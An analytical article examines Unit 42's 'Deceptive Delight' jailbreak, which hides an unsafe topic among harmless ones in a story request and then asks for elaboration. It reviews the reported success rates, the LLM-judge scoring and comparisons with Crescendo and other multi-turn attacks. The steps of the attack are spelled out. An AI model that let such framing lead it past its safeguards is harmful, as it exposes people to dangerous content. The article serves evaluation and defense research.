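# Deceptive Delight: Unit 42's 2024 multi-turn jailbreak of language models

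## What Deceptive Delight is

Deceptive Delight is a technique for getting an AI chatbot to write material that its safety training should prevent. A user puts an unsafe topic among harmless ones, asks the chatbot for a story that connects them, and then asks for more detail, all within two or three messages. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, introduced the technique on 23 October 2024. In the article, Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight*, the researchers describe a test on eight language models, which they left unnamed, and give an average success rate of 64.6%. (A language model is the program inside a chatbot. It produces text a fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from the text before it.)

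The researchers were Jay Chen and Royce Lu. Lakshmanan (2024) quoted them the same day in a news story, *Researchers Reveal ‘Deceptive Delight’ Method to Jailbreak AI Models*. Chen specializes in cloud and AI security and turned to generative AI fairly recently, according to a conference profile (pretalx, *Jay Chen*). In 2025, Chen and Lu gave a talk on how attackers can take over AI agents that run on Amazon's Bedrock service.

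Chen and Lu's employer, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against this kind of attack. It announced a set of AI security products in May 2024 (Palo Alto Networks, 2024). *Secure AI Applications by Design. AI Runtime Security, Now Available* (Patel, 2024), a company blog post dated 11 October, announced the release of one of them, AI Runtime Security, twelve days before the jailbreak article. The current product page, *AI Runtime Security* (Palo Alto Networks), advertises that the product blocks more than 30 types of jailbreak and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text that an AI system processes), and it credits threat intelligence from Unit 42. Unit 42 lists better protection in the company's products among the purposes of its research. The company therefore stands to gain if customers conclude that a model's own safeguards are not enough, which is a reason to look closely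 at how Chen and Lu ran the test, though not evidence that they ran it badly.

### Safeguards, filters and conversations

Developers train a chatbot's model to be helpful, but also to decline some requests. Here, "built-in safeguards" means the tendency to refuse that results from the second kind of training. Because it is only a tendency, the same model may refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another. A jailbreak is an attempt to exploit that inconsistency to make the model produce content that its safety training is meant to prevent. Unit 42 uses "jailbreak" broadly, for attempts to elicit biased and inappropriate content as well as dangerous instructions.

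A content filter is a separate system that sits around the model. It can check the user's message before the model receives it, the reply before the user sees it, or both. Unit 42 explains in a later article on a different jailbreak, *Bad Likert Judge*, that these filters run classification models, which sort text into categories such as "violent" or "acceptable". The filter and the model can fail independently, so one may block harmful content that the other lets through. Filters have to work fast enough not to delay the conversation, and Unit 42 considers them much less capable than the models they protect.

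Chen and Lu switched off all content filters for the Deceptive Delight test because they wanted to measure only the models' built-in safeguards. The published result therefore describes models without these filters, while many commercial chatbots have at least one further layer of protection.

Developers also have the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model before the user's first message. A system prompt might restrict a shopping assistant to questions about orders. Because it is only more text for the model to process, it cannot block anything as a filter can, and it helps only as far as the model follows it.

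All of these safeguards are harder to apply to a conversation than to a single message. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply, and a multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several turns. At each turn the model uses the whole conversation so far, so the meaning of a message can depend almost entirely on what came before. For example, whether a request for more detail is harmless depends on what it refers to. Yet Unit 42 argues that safety measures typically focus on individual messages.

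Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, provide some experimental evidence that the conversation history matters. They ran three other multi-turn attacks against three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then took the difference between the average activations for harmful conversations and for harmless ones. This difference defines a direction, and any new conversation can be scored by how far its activations lie along it. The test is how well these scores separate harmful conversations from harmless ones.

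Separation was best when the models had the full conversation. It generally got worse when the researchers supplied only the latest user message. A checker that examines each message by itself therefore throws away information that would help it. (Husieva and Alvarez did not test Deceptive Delight, so this is evidence about multi-turn attacks as a class.)

### The attack in outline

Before the conversation starts, the attacker picks one unsafe topic and some harmless ones that are unlikely to trigger a refusal. In the first turn, the attacker asks the model for a story that links them all. The request names the unsafe topic openly, but the reply only has to mention it, and plenty of legitimate fiction mentions unpleasant things. The harmless topics set a positive tone.

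In the second turn, the attacker asks the model to say more about each topic in the story, without singling any out. Unit 42 found that the target models often produced unsafe content at this step, while filling in the rest of the story.

In an optional third turn, the attacker asks for more detail on the unsafe topic alone. The replies became more harmful and more specific, and the success rate was usually highest at this turn. Chen and Lu also tried a fourth turn, but it brought no further gain and made some models' replies slightly less harmful. They believe the conversation by then contains so much unsafe text that the safeguards become more likely to respond to it.

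The attack requires no technical skill, access to the model's internals or special software. It also takes few turns, and Unit 42 presents this as the main difference from earlier multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, which opens innocuously and escalates step by step.

Deceptive Delight is slightly unusual among multi-turn attacks because its first message names the unsafe topic outright. The usual worry about such attacks is that no single message looks harmful, but here only the second message would look innocent on its own. A defender could therefore try to catch the attack at the first message, but that message is hard to distinguish from an ordinary request for fiction, since the user has only asked for a story so far.

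### The attention-span explanation

The article's subtitle is "Jailbreak LLMs Through Camouflage and Distraction". "Camouflage" fairly describes what the attacker does, but "distraction" is a claim about what happens inside the model and needs more support.

According to Unit 42, language models have a limited "attention span", or capacity to process and retain context, so they struggle to assess all of a message consistently when it mixes harmless and unsafe material. They may prioritize the harmless parts and overlook or misinterpret the unsafe ones. Chen and Lu compare this to a person who skims a detailed report and misses an important warning.

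"Attention span" is not a technical term for language models, but it is easily confused with two terms that are. One is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. If a conversation outgrows the window, the earliest part drops out and can no longer influence the reply. This is very unlikely to happen in Deceptive Delight, because two or three turns of chat come to perhaps a few thousand words, and leading models in 2024 could typically handle many times that. The target models are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their exact limits.

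The other term is the attention mechanism, the calculation by which a model combines information from different parts of a text. For each position $i$ in the text, the model computes a relevance score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$ that it can draw on, and converts the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The attention weights for each position add up to 1, so a larger weight on one passage means smaller weights elsewhere. The distraction idea could therefore be read literally, and Unit 42 reads it that way in *Bad Likert Judge*, which lists Deceptive Delight among attacks that abuse the attention mechanism to make a model focus on the harmless parts. But a model does this calculation many times in parallel in each of dozens of layers, so a small weight in one calculation doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

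Neither article contains a measurement that would show whether the explanation is correct. Chen and Lu scored the models' replies but did not record attention weights, activations or anything else from inside the models. Their explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but the success rate doesn't confirm it. News coverage repeated it without testing it. SecurityWeek's *‘Deceptive Delight’ Jailbreak Tricks Gen-AI by Embedding Unsafe Topics in Benign Narratives* quotes the explanation as the company's own, while SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers* states a version of it, about limits in models' "contextual awareness", as fact.

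Some of the article's own results don't fit well with the hypothesis that harmless material distracts the model. The third turn should then be the weakest, because the attacker's message no longer asks about anything harmless, yet it was usually the strongest. The harmless material is still there earlier in the conversation, but that was also true in the second turn, when the attacker's message asked about harmless topics as well. More harmless topics should also mean more distraction, and Unit 42 found that adding them did not necessarily help. The success rate with more topics fell because the replies had less to offer on the unsafe topic, so this second result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis.

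Other explanations are possible. A fictional frame may make a model more willing to write things it would refuse to state directly. Or the model may tend to stay consistent with its earlier replies, so that once a topic is part of the story, elaborating on it looks like continuing the same work. This would explain the third turn's strong results rather well. The test can't separate these explanations from distraction because its comparison condition was the bare unsafe request, which had no harmless topics, no story and no earlier turns. To isolate distraction, a researcher would need to keep the story and the turns and remove only the harmless topics.

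The study by Husieva and Alvarez also bears on this, though indirectly. In the attacks they examined, the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless conversations became clearer as the conversation went on. They also computed a direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, as a rough stand-in for refusal, and found that it was only weakly aligned with the harm signal. They take this to mean that the attacks don't suppress the model's internal representation of harm, but that refusal doesn't reliably follow from it. If Deceptive Delight works the same way, it would be wrong to say that the model "overlooks" the unsafe topic.

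That "if" matters because Husieva and Alvarez did not establish causes. They note that the signal may have grown clearer simply because later messages in an attack are more explicit. They also describe a 2025 study by Bullwinkel and colleagues that found something closer to what Chen and Lu have in mind, which points somewhat the other way. In that study, a model's representations of its own replies drifted toward the harmless region as turns accumulated. The study covered five hand-built attacks on a single model.

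The explanation is a poor basis for planning defenses. Someone who took "attention span" literally might expect models with larger context windows to resist the attack, but nothing in the test supports that. The reliability of the measured success rate depends on how Chen and Lu ran and scored the test, whichever explanation is right.

### The authors' own caveats

Chen and Lu are fairly restrained about their findings. They tested only eight models and withheld the names to avoid giving a false impression of any provider. They say the technique targets edge cases and "does not necessarily reflect typical LLM use cases". This is surely true for ordinary users, who have no reason to build such a conversation and are unlikely to create one by accident. It is less reassuring for someone defending a public chatbot, because attackers look for edge cases.

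They also reject the conclusion that AI is inherently insecure or unsafe, and say they believe most models are safe when people operate them responsibly. The test neither directly supports nor contradicts that belief, because it did not measure responsible use or show how often a jailbreak that works on a bare model would work on a complete product. Unit 42 doubts that language models will ever be completely immune to jailbreaks, so it recommends several layers of defense, including the content filters that Chen and Lu had switched off.

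## How to read the 65 percent success rate

The 64.6% figure is an average over 8,000 attempts. Chen and Lu wrote 40 unsafe topics by hand, in six categories: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual, violence and "dangerous". For each topic they built five versions of the attack, which differed in the harmless topics or in how many there were. They then ran each version five times on each model, with all content filters off:

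$$40 \text{ topics} \times 5 \text{ versions} \times 5 \text{ repeats} \times 8 \text{ models} = 8{,}000 \text{ attempts}$$

Each model faced 1,000 attempts, but these were all based on the same 40 topics, so the result is less precise than the number of attempts suggests.

### What counted as a success

Scoring thousands of conversations by hand would take too long, so Chen and Lu used an LLM judge, a language model that rates the target model's replies. The judge scored each reply for harmfulness and for quality, meaning how relevant and detailed it was on the unsafe topic. An attempt counted as successful if both scores were at least 3. Requiring both makes sense for this attack, because a long, mostly harmless story might contain one alarming sentence but no useful detail.

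The article gives the scale as 1–5 in the summary and 0–5 in the section on metrics. Chen and Lu call 3 the mid-point, which is only true of a 1–5 scale. But they also chart the success rate for a pass mark of 1, which would be pointless on a 1–5 scale because every attempt would pass. The pass mark is 3 either way, so the discrepancy mostly matters to someone who wants to repeat the test or interpret the average scores.

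The pass mark matters more. In Unit 42's chart, success rates are highest with a pass mark of 1 or 2 and much lower with 5. Someone who only worries about extremely unsafe and highly detailed replies can therefore expect a rate well below 65%.

Chen and Lu averaged over the repeats, which is the stricter way to count. Some studies count a request as a success if any one of many tries works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one method got 392 tries per request and its rival got one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so that comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. Unit 42's number doesn't have this problem, but it understates what a persistent attacker can achieve by trying again.

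Unit 42 gives the average as the success rate "within" three turns. This could mean that only the third reply counted, or that a conversation counted as a success if either the second or the third reply did, which would give each conversation two chances.

### The results

The average success rate was 5.8% when Chen and Lu sent the unsafe topics directly and 64.6% when they used Deceptive Delight. Rates for individual models under the attack ranged from 48% to 80.6%, according to SC Media, and models with higher rates for direct requests also tended to have higher rates under the attack.

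From the second turn to the third, the average harmfulness score rose by 21% and the average quality score by 33%. These are relative increases in the scores, not percentage-point increases in the success rate. For example, a rise from 3.0 to about 3.6 would be a 21% increase. Neither score rose significantly in a fourth turn.

The success rate was 63.7% with one harmless topic, 68.6% with two and 60.5% with three. Unit 42 describes these differences as "not significant", though it reports no statistical test. The simple average of the three rates is 64.3%, close to the 65% headline figure, which suggests that the headline figure pools all versions of the attack. An attacker who always used two harmless topics would do slightly better than the headline rate.

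Differences between categories were larger. Violence had the highest success rate on most models, while the sexual and hate categories were consistently much lower. Unit 42 suggests that most models have stronger safeguards against sexual content and hate speech. That's plausible, but 40 topics in six categories comes to fewer than seven per category, so a few unusually easy or hard topics could shift a category's rate a lot. The judge may also rate some kinds of harm as more severe than others. Chen and Lu mention both problems. (Their later jailbreak, Bad Likert Judge, produced a different category pattern.)

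### How precise is 64.6%?

Unit 42 gives no margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula for the uncertainty of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent attempts:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.646 \times 0.354}{8000}} \approx 0.0053$$

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, which here gives about ±1 percentage point.

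This range is almost certainly too narrow. Each topic accounts for 200 of the 8,000 attempts, and a topic that is easy to slip past one model in one version is probably easier than average with the other models and versions too. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. On one reading test, where many questions concerned the same passage, the standard error tripled once Miller accounted for the grouping.

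A rough illustration shows how much this could matter here. Suppose the real sample is the 40 topics, drawn from all the unsafe topics that Chen and Lu might have written, and that success rates vary between topics with a standard deviation of 25 points. (The 25 is an assumption, because the article gives no results for individual topics.) The variance of the overall average, in squared percentage points, is then roughly

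$$\frac{25^2}{40} + \frac{1662}{8000} \approx 15.6 + 0.2$$

The first term comes from having only 40 topics. The second comes from the randomness of individual attempts, and 1,662 is the variance within a topic ($0.646 \times 0.354 - 0.25^2$, converted to squared percentage points). The standard error is about 4 points, so the interval is about ±8 points, or 57% to 72%.

Under the same method, a standard deviation of 15 points would give a margin of about ±5 points. The largest possible spread, with every topic either always working or never working, would give about ±15. Testing more topics would narrow the margin a lot, but more repeats would hardly change it because they shrink only the second term, which is already tiny.

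Even the ±8 is approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard formulas of this kind are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and this test had only 40 topics. The calculation also requires a random sample of topics, but two researchers chose these. The ±8 doesn't apply to models outside the test, so the range from 48% to 80.6% is a better guide to how a ninth model would do than any interval around the average.

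None of this threatens the finding that the attack works. The gap between 5.8% and 64.6% is far larger than any of these margins.

### Can the judge be trusted?

The judge is a bigger source of doubt than sampling error, because a biased judge would shift the result no matter how many attempts Chen and Lu ran. They don't report checking their judge against human raters, and rely on two earlier studies instead.

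The first, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), is a benchmark for jailbreaks. It compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 items. The best judge agreed with the experts on 90.7% of them, the figure Unit 42 quotes. But that judge was Llama-3-70B with the benchmark's own instructions, and its task was easier. It only had to give yes-or-no labels to 200 items from single-prompt attacks and 100 harmless examples. Unit 42's judge had to give two graded scores to replies from a conversation that mixed harmless and unsafe material. Performance also depends heavily on the judge, since the other five agreed with the experts on between 56.0% and 90.3% of the same items.

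The 90.7% figure probably describes a different model from the one Unit 42 used as its judge. Chen and Lu say their judge was the model that correlated best with human judges in Judge-Bench, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Judge-Bench and ranked GPT-4o first overall, which suggests that Unit 42 used GPT-4o.

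Judge-Bench is also weak support for using an LLM to judge unsafe content, because toxicity and safety were among the properties on which models agreed least with people. On datasets about medical safety and safety in chatbot conversations, GPT-4o's agreement was close to zero or negative on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The low scores may be partly an artifact, because models sometimes gave explanations instead of ratings and the researchers replaced invalid answers with random ones. Still, Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that language models are "not yet ready to systematically replace human judges", and that researchers need to calibrate them against human ratings on each new dataset, which Chen and Lu did not do when they used the Judge-Bench ranking.

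Later work has had mixed results. *GuidedBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o agreed with one human expert on about 92% of 700 replies to jailbreaks and with another on about 89%, close to the 93% on which the experts agreed with each other. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four other judges with 6,642 human labels on a 1–5 scale, with 3 as the cut-off for harmful, and finds that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

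I'd be wrong to read that second result as a typical error rate, however.

The human raters saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so their sample excluded the plain refusals that any judge can score. The study also covers only single-turn attacks, and GPT-4o was not among its judges.

Judges vary in how reliably they score multi-turn jailbreaks. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of these jailbreaks, two judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two models. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), a judge matched the majority of three experts on 98 of 100 multi-turn conversations, though it rated only whether the last reply fulfilled the request, which is simpler than rating harm and quality. Still, the study shows that checking a judge doesn't require much human labor. Chen and Lu are right that having people score the whole test was impractical,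 but people could have scored a hundred conversations.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how judge errors distort a success rate. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the judge correctly flags a share $t$ of the successful attempts, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

The JailbreakBench judge missed 5.5% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless ones. Those errors nearly cancel here, since a measured rate of 64.6% corresponds to a true rate of 63.9%. The same measurement would correspond to a true rate of about 58% if the judge caught 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 30% of harmless ones, or 85% if it caught only 75% and wrongly flagged 5%.

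The baseline for direct requests was 5.8%. It would have been at least 11.6% if Unit 42's judge had wrongly flagged 11.6% of all harmless replies, so the judge must have had a lower false alarm rate on these replies, most of which were presumably refusals. Its error rate on stories with an unsafe passage could be quite different. Unit 42 argues that the harmless material in these stories can mislead content filters. If it also misled the judge, the true success rate would be higher than 64.6%. If the judge flagged vague stories because they contained alarming words, the true rate would be lower. Only human ratings of the actual replies would settle this.

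### What the comparison with 5.8% shows

Chen and Lu used the direct requests partly to confirm that their topics were harmful enough for most models to refuse. The low baseline therefore partly reflects their choice of topics and does not estimate how often models comply with unsafe requests in general. SC Media goes somewhat too far in reading it as evidence that models are relatively resilient even without filters.

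The baseline is still a strength, because it helps check whether the topics were harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a large jailbreak study in which models complied with 31% to 52% of supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak. Many of those requests were innocuous. Unit 42's baseline was 5.8%, so its 64.6% success rate is unlikely to consist mostly of harmless answers to harmless questions.

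The direct request also got fewer chances than the attack, which used two or three messages, but this doesn't explain Unit 42's result. If each direct request had three independent tries at an average success rate of 5.8%, at most about 16% would succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues did find that repeating direct requests can be surprisingly effective. With 50 tries per request at a setting that makes replies more random, an older Llama model complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

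The 59-point difference is the combined effect of all the attack's features, including the story and the extra turns. A control with a direct request followed by two requests for more detail would have helped to separate the effects of those two features. Without one, the difference is enough to judge whether the attack works, but it is a poor guide to which feature a defense should target.

The choice of topics also limits comparison. Chen and Lu wrote both the topics and the attacks, and may have unintentionally favored topics that fit easily into a story. JailbreakBench publishes 100 harmful requests for such comparisons. Unit 42 cited that benchmark for its judge but didn't use its requests.

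Because the article doesn't name the models, outsiders can't rerun the test on the same ones, check whether a developer has since fixed the weakness, or tell whether the 80.6% success rate belongs to a leading commercial model or a small open one. The article also omits the models' system prompts and randomness settings, both of which can change a success rate. The result describes eight models from 2024, so anyone responsible for a current system would have to test that system.

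### What the press left out

Of five news stories about the test, only SC Media's mentioned that Unit 42 had removed the content filters. SecurityWeek, Lakshmanan (in The Hacker News), ITPro's *This new AI jailbreaking technique lets hackers crack models* and Silicon's *New Jailbreaking Technique 'Deceptive Delight' Discovered* omitted it. SecurityWeek described the 65% as the success rate within three interactions "with the chatbot", which a reader would naturally take to mean a finished product. SecurityWeek and Lakshmanan also left out the 5.8% baseline, so their readers could not tell how much the technique added.

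Lakshmanan also mistakenly treated "multi-turn" and "many-shot" jailbreaks as the same thing. As ITPro explains, a many-shot attack primes the model with many made-up question-and-answer pairs, formatted to look like a conversation in which the model has already complied. This takes a lot of text, so models that can process more text at once are particularly vulnerable. Deceptive Delight uses a short, real conversation in which the model writes its own replies. A limit on message length might therefore hinder a many-shot attack but not Deceptive Delight.

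SC Media, the most careful of the five about the filters, made a misleading comparison of its own. It set the 65% beside a finding from Pillar Security, another company that sells AI security, that about 20% of real-world jailbreak attempts succeed. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that Deceptive Delight is three times as effective as an ordinary jailbreak.

In *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, Sarig (2024) summarizes Pillar's data from more than 2,000 live applications. The 20% is the share of jailbreak attempts that got past those applications' guardrails, whereas Unit 42 had switched off such protections in its tests. The attempts in Pillar's data used many techniques, and some attackers tried dozens of times, so the total includes many clumsy and repeated failures. Unit 42 tested only one technique, carried out by the people who designed it.

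The goals also differed, because Pillar's attackers mainly wanted to steal data. Sarig reports that 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive information. A leak of customer records would count as a serious success there but might score zero on Unit 42's scale, which measures how harmful the content is. A fair comparison would test Deceptive Delight and the other techniques on the same applications, with the same protections on and the same definition of success.

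## How to compare it with Crescendo and other multi-turn attacks

Ranking Deceptive Delight against other multi-turn attacks requires testing them all on the same models and unsafe requests, with the same filters, judge, number of attempts and definition of success.

Test conditions greatly affect success rates. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran Crescendo against a small Llama model with ten different goals. Success rates for individual goals ranged from 23.5% to 100%. The overall rate was 64.2%, almost the same as Deceptive Delight's 64.6%, but the two tests used different requests and scoring, so the similar rates are not evidence that the attacks are equally effective.

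Unit 42 presents Deceptive Delight as simpler than two earlier attacks, Crescendo and the Context Fusion Attack, and says it needs significantly fewer turns. Chen and Lu did not run either earlier attack in their test, so this compares the attacks' designs rather than their results.

### Simpler and shorter

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). It escalates gradually by building each message on the model's last reply. Sun, Zhang and colleagues introduced the Context Fusion Attack in *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles* (2024). It replaces the telltale words in an unsafe request and uses earlier turns to make the request's meaning clear. Both attacks hide the unsafe goal at first, whereas Deceptive Delight names it in the first message.

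Deceptive Delight is simpler than Crescendo in that an attacker can plan all its messages in advance, while the automated version of Crescendo needs a second language model to read each reply and write the next message. Deceptive Delight is also shorter, but the difference is smaller than Crescendo's ten-round maximum suggests. Russinovich and colleagues set that maximum, but one of their working examples has only three messages. According to Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, Crescendo often takes fewer than five interactions.

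A fixed script also can't respond to a refusal. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested one attack tool with a budget of seven turns, first with a single fixed plan and then with a language model that revised its plans during the conversation. Success rose from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 27% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash, but the second setup also had several plans to choose from, so adaptation may not explain the whole gain. An attacker who adjusted Deceptive Delight to the model's replies might do better than Unit 42's script did.

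### Crescendo's two success rates

Russinovich and colleagues took 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and ran automated Crescendo ten times on each. If the model refused a message, the tool deleted that message from the conversation and tried another wording, up to ten times per run. A run succeeded if the judge rated at least one reply as fulfilling the task.

The Crescendo paper reports an average success rate across all runs of 56.2% on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. If a task counts as broken when any of its ten runs worked, the rates are 98% on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro.

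Most of the difference comes from the extra chances. If every task worked in 56.2% of runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.562)^{10} \approx 0.9997$$

The actual figure is slightly lower because tasks vary in difficulty, and one of the 50 never worked on GPT-4.

Crescendo's 98% and Deceptive Delight's 64.6% therefore don't show that Crescendo is the stronger attack. Unit 42 made 25 attempts per topic on each model, so it could have reported a comparable figure, the share of topic-and-model pairs with at least one success, but it published only averages. That share could be as low as 64.6%, if every pair either always worked or never did, or as high as 100%.

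The 56.2% and 82.6% are averages too, which makes them a more tempting comparison. But almost everything else about the two tests differed:

| | Deceptive Delight | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Eight, unnamed | GPT-4 and Gemini Pro |
| Requests | 40 topics that Unit 42 wrote | 50 tasks from a public collection |
| Length | Two or three messages | Up to ten rounds |
| After a refusal | Not reported | New wording, up to ten times per run |
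| Judge | One language model, which gave two scores | GPT-4, plus a second GPT-4 check that could reverse the verdict |
| Success | Both scores at least 3 | At least one reply fulfills the task |
| Content filters | Off | Apparently off for Gemini Pro, unclear for GPT-4 |

The averages don't show that Deceptive Delight beats Crescendo on GPT-4 or loses to it on Gemini Pro, because Unit 42's eight models may include neither. Changing only the model moved Crescendo's average by 26 points and Deceptive Delight's from 48% to 80.6%. Both gaps are larger than the differences between the two attacks' averages.

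The Crescendo paper contains a much fairer comparison, in which Russinovich and colleagues ran four rival attacks on the same tasks and models with the same judging. The best rival averaged 40.0% on GPT-4 and 42.4% on Gemini Pro. The paper's figure of "29-61% higher performance" on GPT-4 expresses the gap as a share of Crescendo's own rate, and the gap is 16 to 34 percentage points. The conditions were still not perfectly equal. For instance, the researchers had to rebuild one rival with substitute examples, and they had designed the winner, Crescendo, themselves. The comparison did not include Deceptive Delight or the Context Fusion Attack.

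### Unit 42's later tests

Bad Likert Judge, a later Unit 42 attack, also takes several turns and exploits a model's ability to rate how harmful a text is. The researchers tested it on six unnamed models in 1,440 cases. They report the average gain over direct requests as both "more than 60%" and "over 75 percentage points". The second figure is hard to reconcile with the article's other results. One model's success rate reached only 32% under the attack and another's rose by 28 points, so the other four would need to average gains of about 97 points, but no model's success rate exceeded 87.6%.

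The results by category are more informative. Deceptive Delight did worst on hate and sexual content, which led Unit 42 to suggest that most models have stronger safeguards for those topics. Under Bad Likert Judge, either hate or sexual content had the highest or joint-highest success rate of any safety category on four of the six models. On one of the other two models, sexual content had the lowest rate. Yet direct requests in both categories had a 0% success rate on five of the six models.

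So these models refused direct requests of this kind, but a different attack got past those refusals. Deceptive Delight's rates on these topics may be low partly because the attack doesn't suit them. Violence is common in ordinary fiction and may be easier to work into a story than hate speech. This weakens Unit 42's suggestion but doesn't refute it, because the two tests used different topics and perhaps different models. The Deceptive Delight results don't give developers good reason to assume that hate and sexual content need less protection.

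In January 2025, Unit 42 ran Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo against a distilled model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A distilled model is a smaller one that learns from the outputs of a larger one. All three attacks worked. The tests are evidence that Deceptive Delight can succeed on a model from a named developer and can produce malicious code as well as unsafe prose. They don't help rank the attacks, because Unit 42 refers to high success rates without giving figures and used each attack for different goals.

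The largest of these later studies is Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, with data up to 10 November 2024. The researchers tested 17 chatbots and text generators by hand through their public web pages, so any protections the products had were active. People rather than a language model judged the replies. On safety goals such as malware and hateful content, Crescendo succeeded 43.2% of the time and Bad Likert Judge 45.9%.

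The two attacks are effectively tied. Each was tried roughly 2,100 times on these goals, so the 2.7-point difference would have a margin of about ±3 points even if all the attempts were independent. They weren't, because the researchers replayed each prompt five times.

The study did not include Deceptive Delight, which Unit 42 had published less than three weeks before the cutoff. The researchers say they picked the two multi-turn attacks they had "observed to be the most effective", so Deceptive Delight may have done worse in their trials, but they give no figures for it and don't explain the omission.

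### Does the story matter more than the turns?

Storytelling, Unit 42's name for hiding a harmful request inside a fictional scenario, was the most effective technique in the 17-product study and needed only one message. Its success rate on the safety goals ranged from 52.1% to 73.9%. It did best on malware, where Bad Likert Judge reached 56.7% and Crescendo 52.5%.

Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that multi-turn attacks are generally more effective on safety goals. Their average success rates were 39.5% to 54.6%, depending on the goal, compared with 20.7% to 28.3% for single-turn attacks. But the single-turn average covers six techniques, including some very weak ones. One of these, an old trick that tells the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, worked less than 10% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that comparing their two best multi-turn attacks with a broad range of single-turn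 ones may bias the result.

Deceptive Delight combines a story with several turns, so the storytelling result raises the possibility that the attack succeeds mostly because of the story. Unit 42's original test doesn't show whether this is true, because Chen and Lu never tried removing the early turns.

Russinovich and colleagues ran a small control test on Crescendo of a kind that Deceptive Delight lacks. They took a working three-message attack that aimed to get profanity from a Llama 2 model and dropped the first message. The estimated success rate fell from 99.9% to 17.3%. It fell below 1% when they kept all three messages but named the forbidden word in the last one instead of referring back to the model's reply. The test covered only one example on one model, and the researchers estimated success from the likely first word of the reply rather than judging a full answer.

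The test shows that the early messages mattered, but it doesn't show that they had to be separate turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked this by taking five successful Crescendo conversations and pasting each one, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. In both versions of the small Llama model they studied, the internal representations of the final answer were nearly identical to those in the real conversation, and the attack generally still worked. Crescendo therefore seems to depend on the text before the last request, and it makes little difference whether that text arrives in one message or several. Separate turns are still useful to an attacker in practice because the model then writes most of the text itself.

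Li and colleagues provide evidence from the other direction, by adding turns without adding useful context. Using 100 harmful requests, they compared a direct request, up to ten rephrased repeats of it, and an attack that escalates from safe, related topics:

| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
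| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition barely helped, so a long conversation is not enough by itself. A second experiment, on seven models, compared steadily escalating the early questions with repeating mild ones or shuffling the order. Escalation was never worse than the alternatives, but on three models one of them did just as well. There is therefore stronger evidence that earlier content matters than that it has to escalate.

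Evidence from other attacks suggests that the extra messages alone explain little of Deceptive Delight's jump from 5.8% to 64.6%, and that the story explains more. The extra turns probably contribute something, since replies became more harmful and more detailed from the second turn to the third. A direct test would compare requests with and without the story, each sent in a single message and spread over three. If the story in a single message did nearly as well as the full attack, it would be misleading to treat Deceptive Delight as mainly a multi-turn problem.

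### Single-turn and multi-turn tests since 2025

Newer studies have mostly compared single-turn with multi-turn testing in general. In November 2025, the networking company Cisco, which also sells AI security products, published a study of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study is titled *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, according to DIGIT. Success rates for multi-turn attacks ranged from 25.86% on Google's model to 92.78% on Mistral's, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. These were two to ten times the single-turn rates.

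Cisco's next study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), had less uniform results. It tested 15 closed models in May 2026, without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Some models that looked safe against single messages did far worse in conversation. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18.10% to 73.35%. But three Amazon models had multi-turn rates 26 to 35 points lower than their single-turn rates.

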